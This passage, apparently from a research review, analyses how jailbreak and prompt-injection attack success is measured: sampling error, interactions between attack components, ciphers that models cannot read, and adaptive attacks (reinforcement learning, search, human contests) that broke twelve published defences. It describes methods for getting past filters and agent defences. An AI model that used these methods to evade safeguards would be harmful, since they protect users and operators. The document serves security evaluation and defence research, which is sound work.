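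Under these rules, a company can compare two models it tests this week, or check a model before and after an update if it keeps the old version of garak. It can't compare its score with one a competitor published last year. A matching checksum also doesn't show that the two targets had equivalent filters or system prompts.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge and a sensible choice of attacks, a success rate measured on a limited number of requests is uncertain. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, a rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. By the usual approximation, narrowing the margin to three percentage points either way would take nearly 1,100 requests. Most safety datasets have between 100 and 500, and researchers often use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be greater than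 the interval suggests, because models answer with some randomness and future requests may differ from those in the dataset.

Comparing two models request by request narrows the margin of error, because it removes some of the variation caused by some requests being harder than others. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests and reported the differences they observed without claiming that any are statistically significant.

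The margin of error for a ranking based on many attacks depends on whether the average is meant to describe only those attacks or the wider population of similar attacks. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the particular questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

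Attacks raise the same issue. In OpenRT, the average attack success rate is 36.7% for GPT-5.1 and 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of 3.3 points before rounding. Each rate is based on 7,000 results, from 35 attacks on 200 requests. If these 35 attacks are the only ones that matter and the results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is only about 1.3 points, and Gemini looks reliably safer.

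If the 35 attacks represent a wider range of possible attacks, the margin of error grows to between eight and nine points and the order of the two models is uncertain, because their results differ so much on individual attacks. CipherChat succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-5.1 and none to Gemini, while Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 3.5% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 73.5% to Gemini. The larger margin is only a rough guide, because OpenRT's developers did not choose their attacks at random. Still, it is probably closer to what a reader wants to know, and it suggests that many models in neighbouring places in such a ranking are tied.

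### What a statistical model could separate

A tester who keeps the individual results can do better than average them. One option is a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool for data in which several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three ordinary benchmarks. For red teaming, a simple version would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + mᵢ + aⱼ + cᵢⱼ + rₖ

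Here p is the probability that attack j succeeds against model i on request k, and μ is a baseline. The term mᵢ is the model's general vulnerability, aⱼ is the attack's general strength, and rₖ is how easily the request succeeds. The attack-by-model term, cᵢⱼ, measures how much better or worse attack j does against model i than the general terms predict.

This last term determines whether changing the attacks can change the ranking. If every cᵢⱼ is zero, the more vulnerable of two models is more vulnerable under every attack, and any suite will rank them the same way apart from chance. By contrast, model A's odds of failing are one sixth of model B's under template attacks (1 to 9 against 2 to 3) and six times B's under multi-turn attacks (4 to 1 against 2 to 3). If the two kinds of attack get equal weight, the models have the same general vulnerability and differ only in the attack-by-model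 terms. An accurate report would then describe two different weaknesses and rank neither model first.

Researchers have begun to use such statistical models in red teaming, though mostly to study other interactions. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) includes separate effects for the model and the attack strategy, and lets the effect of adding images vary between models. It also allows for differences between prompts and between participants. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) lets the effect of a strategy vary with the language of the prompt, and the combined effect of language and images vary with the model. Neither description includes a term for how a strategy's effect varies between models, which is the most important one for ranking them.

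The method also shows how consistent a model is. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions and reports that language models averaged about 83% on each. On one set, the models were fairly consistent when they answered the same question again, and most of the variation was between questions. On the other, they were less consistent on each question. In red teaming, the same analysis could show whether a model's failures are concentrated on a few requests or spread across many, if the tester runs each combination of attack, model and request several times.

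Statistical analysis can't correct measurement errors. If a judge is more lenient towards one model's responses to a certain attack, or a series of crashed runs is recorded as failures, the error looks the same as an attack-by-model effect. The estimates also directly describe only the attacks in the table. A tester can use the spread of the attack-by-model terms to predict how a model will perform against a new attack of a similar kind, but the predicted range would be very wide for models whose results vary as much across attacks as those in OpenRT.

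## Combining attack components

HarmBench and OpenRT rank models on attacks that run one at a time, but an attacker can also combine components, for instance by translating a request and then setting it inside a story. The effect of one component often depends on which others are present, so a tester cannot reliably predict a combination's success rate by adding up the effects of its separate parts.

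### Measuring an interaction

Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. For two components, it is

Interaction = (p₁₁ − p₁₀) − (p₀₁ − p₀₀)

Each p is a success rate, and the subscripts show whether each component is present (1) or absent (0). The first bracket is the effect of adding the story to a translated request, and the second is its effect on an untranslated one. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero. Here is an invented example with success rates in per cent.

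| Components present | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (p₀₀) | 5 | 5 |
| Translation only (p₁₀) | 20 | 20 |
| Story only (p₀₁) | 10 | 10 |
| Both (p₁₁) | 60 | 8 |

For model X the interaction is (60 − 20) − (10 − 5) = +35 points, and for model Y it is (8 − 20) − (10 − 5) = −17 points. If the components' effects simply added, the combined rate would be 25% for both models. Testing each component separately would make the models look equally safe, although X is more than seven times as vulnerable to the combination.

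Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so effects shrink near those limits and produce an apparent interaction. Using log-odds, as in the statistical model for ranking, reduces this problem. On that scale, the separate results predict a success rate of about 35% for the combination, so the example still has a positive interaction for X and a negative one for Y. Interactions are also harder to measure than single rates because each one combines the errors of four rates. With 100 requests per cell and independent errors, the margins of error are about ±14 percentage points for X and ±12 for Y.

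### Stronger attackers and different targets

In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) introduced the JailTrickBench benchmark and used it to vary eight factors one at a time. Four concern the target: its size, fine-tuning, system prompt and chat template. The other four are the attacker's helper model, the length of an adversarial suffix, the query budget and the type of harm requested.

They then combined several of these factors into three attackers and three targets of increasing strength, and tested each attacker against each target. The table gives PAIR's success rates, in per cent, on AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4.

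| Target | Weakest attacker | Middle attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (Vicuna 7B) | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| Middle (Vicuna 13B) | 16 | 18 | 80 |
| Strongest (Llama 2 13B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the weakest attacker with the strongest adds 16 points on the weakest target, 64 on the middle one and none on the strongest. The gain is 48 points larger on the middle target than on the weakest, which is the interaction between attacker and target. In the single-factor test, replacing the helper model Vicuna 13B with GPT-4 raised success from 8% to 30%. That 22-point gain would have been a very poor estimate of the gains on the middle and strongest targets.

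The experiment can't show which component caused the interaction, because each step changes several at once. The strongest attacker has both a better helper and a larger budget than the others, and the targets differ in their system prompts, templates and underlying models. The result also depends on the judge. When Xu and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, the strongest attacker gained 32 points on Llama 2 instead of none. Llama 2 had evidently often stopped using the refusal phrases without giving an answer that GPT-4 classified as harmful.

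Their test of chat templates shows a cleaner interaction. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts by selection and mutation, succeeded on 28% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 14% of those to Llama 3 8B with each model's default template. With a generic template, the rates were 46% and 68%. The change raised the rate by 18 points for Llama 2 and 54 for Llama 3, an interaction of 36 points that made Llama 3 the more vulnerable of the two.

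### Attacks built from many transformations

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for composing jailbreaks. Its basic units, called primitives, each turn one piece of text into another, for example by encoding it or adding a persona. A program applies several primitives in sequence, so the same primitives in a different order make a different attack.

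Among 10,460 attacks that the system generated against six models, success generally rose with the number of primitives. Combining disguises may therefore make an attack stronger, but this result doesn't establish whether the primitives interact. The system kept its more successful attacks as examples for later ones, so long programs may have done well partly because they were based on good short ones. To measure an interaction, a tester would have to run the same program with and without each primitive on the same requests.

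More components don't always help: the ReCode attack that He and colleagues assembled worked better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without its code-style framing.

### A full grid of settings

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack called bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter-substitution code through worked examples and then sends a request in that code. They tried all 36 combinations of six levels of scrambling and six numbers of examples, using 100 HarmBench requests and three small open models. The success rates below, in per cent, are for the four combinations of the lowest and highest values of each setting on each model.

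| Letters changed | Examples | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81 | 37 | 1 |
| None | 10 | 49 | 39 | 7 |
| All 26 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| All 26 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction between full scrambling and the extra examples is +15 points for Mistral, −2 for Qwen and −6 for Llama. The extra examples lower Mistral's rate by 32 points without scrambling but by only 17 with it, because the rate then reaches zero. Mistral's positive interaction therefore doesn't mean that the two components help each other.

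Every model's highest rate in the grid comes from a configuration that changes no letters and so disguises nothing. This also affects how to interpret Maple and colleagues' Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is the gap between the best and mean success rates, divided by the best. Over the full grid it is between 0.80 and 0.86, which suggests that the best result is highly untypical, but over the six configurations without scrambling it is only 0.19 to 0.39. The measure therefore depends heavily on how many useless settings the tester includes.

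Some components hardly interact. In a second experiment, Maple and colleagues tested each of three sets of instructions for PAIR's helper model with one, two and three rounds of refinement. On Mistral, instructions to appeal to authority beat instructions to use role-play by 5 points after one round and 16 after three. On Qwen, the leads were 7 and 14 points. These interactions, increases of 11 and 7 points in the lead, are within the range of chance for 100 requests. The authority instructions were also the best of the three after one, two and three rounds, so a tester could have picked them from the one-round results alone.

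### When a model can't read the disguise

The scrambled requests probably failed on these small models at least partly because the models couldn't read them. A low success rate under a disguise can mean that the model understood the request and refused, or that it never understood. In simplified form,

Success rate = (chance of understanding the request) × (chance of a harmful answer once understood)

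Suppose that one model understands 20% of disguised requests and answers 90% of the ones it understands, while a more capable model understands 90% and answers 20% of those. The disguise succeeds 18% of the time against both, so the models are currently equally resistant to an attacker who has only this disguise. But the less capable model is protected almost entirely by its failure to understand the requests. If an update enabled it to understand 90% of them and it still answered 90% of those, the success rate would rise to 81%.

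This confound can also produce negative interactions. Two disguises may each get past a model's refusals when used alone, but together make the request unreadable to the model. This could explain Model Y's drop to 8%, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about the model's safety training.

Even a model that reads the request correctly may answer it badly. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent. Their judge therefore scores a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is, so the score measures the model's ability as well as its willingness to answer.

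Souly and colleagues ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks to separate their effect on refusals from their effect on a model's ability. In the first, they applied the jailbreaks to 313 forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer anyway, so any difference in scores between jailbreaks had to come from their effect on its ability. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. Exceptions included PAIR and a method based on persuasion, which got useful answers from the safety-trained models.

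In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy, using questions with known correct answers. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. All the jailbreaks they tested overcame the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

Jailbreaks appear to reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless questions from five biology-related benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy rose strongly with success at decoding, and Opus 4.5 could read several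 ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

A fixed suite of ciphers can therefore make a weaker model look safer than a stronger one from the same developer. The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of question. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. Some attacks barely affect the answer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds a prefix designed to get past a safety filter but leaves the question readable, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by 2%.

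The study covers only Claude models and assumes that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Testers can still use its method as a control by sending harmless questions through the same disguise to check whether each model can read and answer them. If a model fails on these, its failure to answer harmful questions isn't evidence that it can resist the attack.

A lenient judge can hide the same problem by counting a confused answer as a success. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages that are rare in training data. Across three models, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and on 2.7% when it also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They reviewed 50 responses from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The success rate of persuasion attacks fell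 only from 62% to 53% under the same change of judge. Translation therefore ranks above persuasion with the first judge but far below it with the second, so the choice of judge also affects how disguises compare.

### Millions of combinations

Even a large test can cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a framework from the security company Dreadnode with more than 45 attacks and 450 transformations. Pairing each attack with one transformation gives 45 × 450 = 20,250 combinations. Using two different transformations, where order matters, gives 45 × 450 × 449, or about 9.1 million. Some combinations make no sense, such as an image transformation in a text-only attack, but most components also have their own settings, which multiply the total.

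*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) estimates that running 70 jailbreaks on 14 models with 11,279 requests takes about 107,000 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), including judging. At the same time per response, testing one model on 100 requests would take roughly 20,000 GPU hours for all the single pairings. The ordered pairs would take nearly nine million hours, or about 1,000 years on one processor. Attacks that search for a prompt would need far more time.

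Dheekonda and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 attack goals. An AI agent chose three attacks and five transformation settings, including no transformation. The resulting 15 pairings are less than 0.1% of the available pairings of one attack with one transformation. The framework displays a success rate for each pairing, which a tester needs to calculate interactions. But the run contained 674 attacks, and trying every pairing on every goal would have taken 1,020. The agent must therefore have tried some pairings on fewer goals than others, and differences between their success rates may partly reflect which goals it used.

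### Full, sampled and searched coverage

A tester who can't run every combination has to run a small set in full, sample a larger set, or search for combinations that work.

Testing every configuration in a small set, like the 36 configurations of bijection learning, gives every model the same test and reveals every interaction within the set. It also shows the share of requests that succeed under at least one configuration, which Maple and colleagues call union coverage. For Mistral, this was 100%, compared with 81% for the best single configuration. Some of that increase may come from giving each request 36 attempts instead of one.

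Random sampling can cover a much larger set. If testers use the same random list of combinations on every model, the models' average success rates are comparable, and a few hundred combinations give a decent estimate of each average. But a random sample can easily miss rare, powerful combinations. If one combination in 1,000 works well against a model, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

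Search finds these combinations more efficiently because it uses early results to decide what to try next. In h4rm3l, a language model proposes 20 new programs in each round, based on 15 earlier ones. The system tests each program on five requests and adds the programs with above-average success to the pool of examples. Its best version favours successful examples more strongly as the search continues, much as PyRIT's technique selector favours techniques that have already worked on the target.

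The set of attacks that a search tests therefore differs from model to model. The average success rate of h4rm3l's 20 best attacks passed 80% within ten rounds on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but took more than 60 rounds to do so on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The difference between these models would have looked large after ten rounds and small after a much longer search. Unless the tester reports the number of rounds, a reader can't tell whether a model has few weaknesses or the search ended too early to find them.

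Scores from the search are also likely to be too high. An attack that succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of succeeding on all five requests, so about 30 of every 1,000 such attacks would get a perfect score. Doumbouya and colleagues retested their ten best attacks for each model, along with 22 existing ones, on all six models using 50 requests. The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others. Those developed for Llama 3 70B did not transfer to Llama 3 8B, although attacks developed for any of the models worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The results for the two Claude models aren't comparable with the rest, because Anthropic noticed the harmful content and added filters to the researchers' account.

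Even when every model is retested on the same final list, the models used in the search face some attacks tailored to them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore excludes from its tests any model used to create or optimise the attacks. This makes comparisons between the remaining models on a fixed list fairer, but those models then face only transferred attacks, which may miss the combinations each is most vulnerable to.

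### Experiments that need separable parts

Interactions between components make single-component results unreliable, but researchers can measure these interactions only because libraries let them change one component at a time. If an attack is written as a single block of code, they must separate its components before they can test the four combinations in the interaction formula. The code for each component in *OpenRT* is independent, but the components' effects on a model may still depend on each other.

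The experiments can be fairly small if a threat model narrows the choice of components. Ten components, each present or absent, can be combined in 1,024 ways, but a tester who only wants to measure interactions between pairs needs 56 cells: one with no components, ten with one and 45 with two. With 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in each cell, that is 11,200 responses per model. This design fixes the order of the components and can't detect effects that require three together, but it would detect the difference between models X and Y. The harmless requests would help to show whether Y had resisted the combination or failed to understand it.

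## Twelve defences retested with adaptive attacks

A library can recombine the attacks it stores, but a real attacker can also study the target and change strategy. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences that resist stored attacks also resist this kind of attacker. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using a method chosen for each one. Attacks on most of these defences had near-zero success rates in the developers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

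### Four ways to run one loop

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising candidates, and adjusts how it produces the next ones.

The team used the gradient attack, GCG, against only one defence. They consider gradient methods unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

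In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training proposes an input, receives the response and its score, and tries again, for five rounds in total. The team ran 32 of these sessions for each test item and adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. They also gave the model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of them, along with their results, and writes eight new versions. Another model rates each version from 1 to 10 for how close it came to succeeding, since a yes-or-no score would not show which attempts to build on until one succeeded. Each search could send up to 800 queries to the target.

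The fourth kind of attacker was human, recruited through an online competition.

None of these methods was fundamentally new. The team adapted them to each defence mainly by changing the scoring and the feedback. Against a filter, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict.

### Stored and adaptive attacks on the same tasks

The team tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent using simulated tools such as email and a messaging service. The attacker plants text in something the agent reads, and a program checks whether the agent then carries out the attacker's task. The team used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's.

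Two of the eight defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to mark which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Four are filters, separate classifiers that look for malicious text. MELON secretly runs the agent a second time, with a harmless request to summarise in place of the user's request. If the agent repeats any of its tool calls, MELON treats those calls as the result of an injection. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, so it has its own column in the table.

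Each cell gives the success rate in per cent for one stored AgentDojo template, followed by the rate for the adaptive search.

| Type | Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
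| Filter | Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against the two prompting defences were as low as 1% with static attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the static benchmark, and search reached 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with a 71% attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

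The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already had a rate of only 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the stored template's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so even a static test showed that it did little. The 95% figure also doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. The team concludes that prompting defences add no robustness, but the rate for GPT-5 Mini without any defence was 75%, so Spotlighting may have helped there. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

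The stored template never succeeded in 12 of the 32 combinations in the table. Search succeeded in 69% of scenarios on average for those 12, compared with 93% for the other 20. A zero for the template was therefore a weak sign that a system was harder to break, although eight of the 12 zeros were for GPT-5 Mini. It was almost useless for predicting how often an adaptive attacker would succeed, since the search results for those 12 ranged from 47% to 89%.

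The number of attempts may explain part of each gap. The static figure comes from a single template, while a search succeeds if any of up to 800 candidates works. But successful searches usually needed far fewer. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the combination.

The filters also tended to make the agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking a lot of text in general.

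The other four defences faced different tests. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, but the attacker made it print a chosen phrase in every case tested. Data Sentinel uses a hidden check to detect whether an input has changed the model's task. The attacker evaded the check and switched the model between sentiment analysis and spam detection. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

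### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know whether a defence was in place.

The search attack had also run on 29 of the scenarios. For each of these, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because it treats a crowd as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people.

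Success rates per submission are even harder to compare. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting in place and 28.8% without it. This is probably because people with different levels of skill and persistence worked on the two challenges, not because Spotlighting helped the attackers.

Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. On scenarios from a separate 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red had a much higher average success rate than the human participants. Testers can therefore no longer assume that humans are the stronger attackers, although an average success rate does not measure whether anyone in a crowd succeeds, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of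 attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

### Why the static tests failed

Some of the defences were trained on attacks much like those in the tests. The developers of MetaSecAlign and StruQ trained their models on example injections, and most of the filters are classifiers trained on known attacks. A low success rate for similar attacks shows that the training worked, but not that it generalises to different attacks.

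Some of the original tests were also narrow. StruQ's developers measured its resistance to GCG mainly with one injected instruction to print a fixed phrase, and reported an attack success score of 0.04. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran GCG with varied instructions on 50 cases and got 0.80. When they adapted the attack to the way StruQ marks instructions and data, the score rose to 1.00. Most of the increase therefore came from varying the injected instructions.

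A search with a small budget can miss a weakness. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attacker's first attempts were simple and all failed. Midway through training it found a few inputs that partly worked, and its score then rose quickly. A tester who stopped before that point would have concluded that the defence was robust.

Sometimes an adaptive attack's search never gets started. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer defence, tested PISmith, an attack that trains an attacker model against each target. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness, because a failed optimisation run doesn't show that a stronger attacker would fail.

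Benchmarks also affect which defences get published. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter. None of them stops new attacks, but each has an independent 10% chance of blocking nearly all the stored ones. The chance that at least one version looks excellent is 88%, and the developer will publish that version. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the least resistant to new attacks. Their AgentDojo results don't show this pattern, since the combinations with a static rate of zero were harder to break on average. Still, such selection would make a published zero less informative than a zero on a benchmark the developer had never used.

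### Stronger attacks or the same test

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, which they did not set out to rank. They followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks, base models and definition of success vary. For example, PIGuard's 71% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while MELON's 76% is for Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini, MELON's rate is 89%, which makes the gap between the two defences 18 points rather than 5.

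Even within the AgentDojo table, the tests differed somewhat between defences. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which have no equivalent for the prompting defences. For Protect AI, the team also left out some tasks because the filter removed the secret the attacker was seeking, mistaking it for an attack.

None of this weakens the paper's main claim, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken. Tailoring the attack to the defence makes the evidence stronger. Ranking the defences, however, would require attacks that come equally close to the best possible attack on each one, and nobody knows how close these attacks came.

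Tailored attacks are also hard to repeat. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that other researchers can reproduce almost none of the adaptive attackers on new models, because most teams withhold their code or attacker models to prevent misuse. The one open-source attacker that Kurakin and colleagues found succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with external defences switched on.

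Testers can instead standardise the attacker and let it adapt. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and may test up to 320 candidates per scenario. They ran it on 100 scenarios where the attacker's goal is a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. A model that spots only harmful requests therefore has no advantage. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

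| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |

The four targets rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them change greatly. With the weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash looks much closer to Gemini 4 Argon than to Kimi K3. With the stronger attacker and the full budget, it is nine points above Kimi K3 and 56 below Argon.

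This is a much fairer comparison of models than the 12 retests, but the attacker may still suit some targets better than others because its agents began with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In another experiment, the agents started with no stored strategies. When they could save successful strategies from one scenario to the next, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to attacks by Argon fell from 35% to 5%. However, saving strategies also meant that each target would face an attacker with different experience.

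*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) takes a similar approach. It fixes 21 scenarios, the attacker models and the scoring, but lets the attacker adapt over several rounds. The attacker's success rate on the first turn is only 0–1%, so a benchmark built from stored opening messages would make every defender look safe.

Tailoring attacks to a defence may also come to take less work, although Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could automate it. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes AI coding assistants that read a defence's code, identify its hidden assumptions and write attacks to exploit them. Across three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, this raised success rates by as much as 50–60%. If testers used the same assistant for the same amount of time on every target, they could compare tailored attacks more fairly, though the assistant might still be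 better at analysing some defences than others.

### How much effort should an attacker get?

The operator of a commercial service can limit queries and block accounts, and an attacker who plants text on a web page may never learn whether the attack worked. A defence that attackers break only after hundreds of attempts, guided by its confidence scores, might therefore work well enough in practice. *RAISED* treats stored attacks as a separate threat model because some attackers cannot repeatedly query a particular defended model. Wallace and colleagues say that their test inflates success rates compared with real attacks because it leaves out protections around the model.

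Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether each defence works, not how hard it is to beat. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so that the attacker's limitations don't affect the result. A defence may depend on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can beat in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

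This is the right standard for a developer who claims that a defence stops prompt injection, but an operator who wants to know how many attacks will succeed next month needs a test with a realistic attack budget. The dispute matters less for most of the 12 defences because successful searches on AgentDojo typically needed fewer than 100 queries. A strict query limit could stop some of these searches, but an attacker with several accounts could get around a looser one.

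Attackers can also practise on a simulation of the target. GPT-Red did this before attacking a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Limits on the live system would not have affected the practice runs, though few outsiders would have such a good simulation.

Access to the target model still affects how often attacks succeed. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks built on small open models almost always failed against GPT-5. When the attack search could query GPT-5 directly, about 5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of four runs worked on 30% of the 80 task pairs. Success also depended on the attacker model. The success rate per attempt was 0.4%, rather than 4.7%, when the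 smaller GPT-5 Mini wrote attacks meant to work across many tasks.

Two attacks with equal budgets can also differ greatly in strength. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compared a trained attacker with an evolutionary search on GPT-5 Nano. Both used the same underlying model to write attacks, the same critic and the same number of queries. The trained attacker succeeded 36.57% of the time and the search 13.9%. The search used in the 12 retests was also evolutionary, so a trained attacker might have done better against some of the defences with the same number of queries.

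### Repaired defences

Later studies confirmed that MetaSecAlign is weak. *Claudini* (2026) describes attack algorithms that AI agents developed on unrelated models. The best ones succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the strongest existing method after tuning. A sufficiently strong generic attack can therefore also find weaknesses that stored attacks miss.

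*SecOPD* (2026) reports success rates against MetaSecAlign of 28.9% for stored attacks and 94.0% for PISmith, an adaptive attack. Another attack, which the paper calls "basic adaptive", reached only 5.5%, so adaptive attacks are not necessarily stronger than stored ones. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compared the strongest attack of each kind on several defences for a small Qwen model. The average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

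Newer defences do much better against the attacks that broke MetaSecAlign. PISmith succeeded on only 9.0% of examples against SecOPD, even though the team trained a separate attacker for it. *SecPO* (2026) describes a defence trained partly on injections generated by an automated search. Compared with MetaSecAlign on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced the success rate of a genetic search from 89.1% to 12.3%, of TAP from 84.6% to 12.2%, and of PISmith from 95.1% to 7.0%. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), the success rate against MetaSecAlign rises steadily as an attacker model trains, but stays much lower against the paper's own defence.

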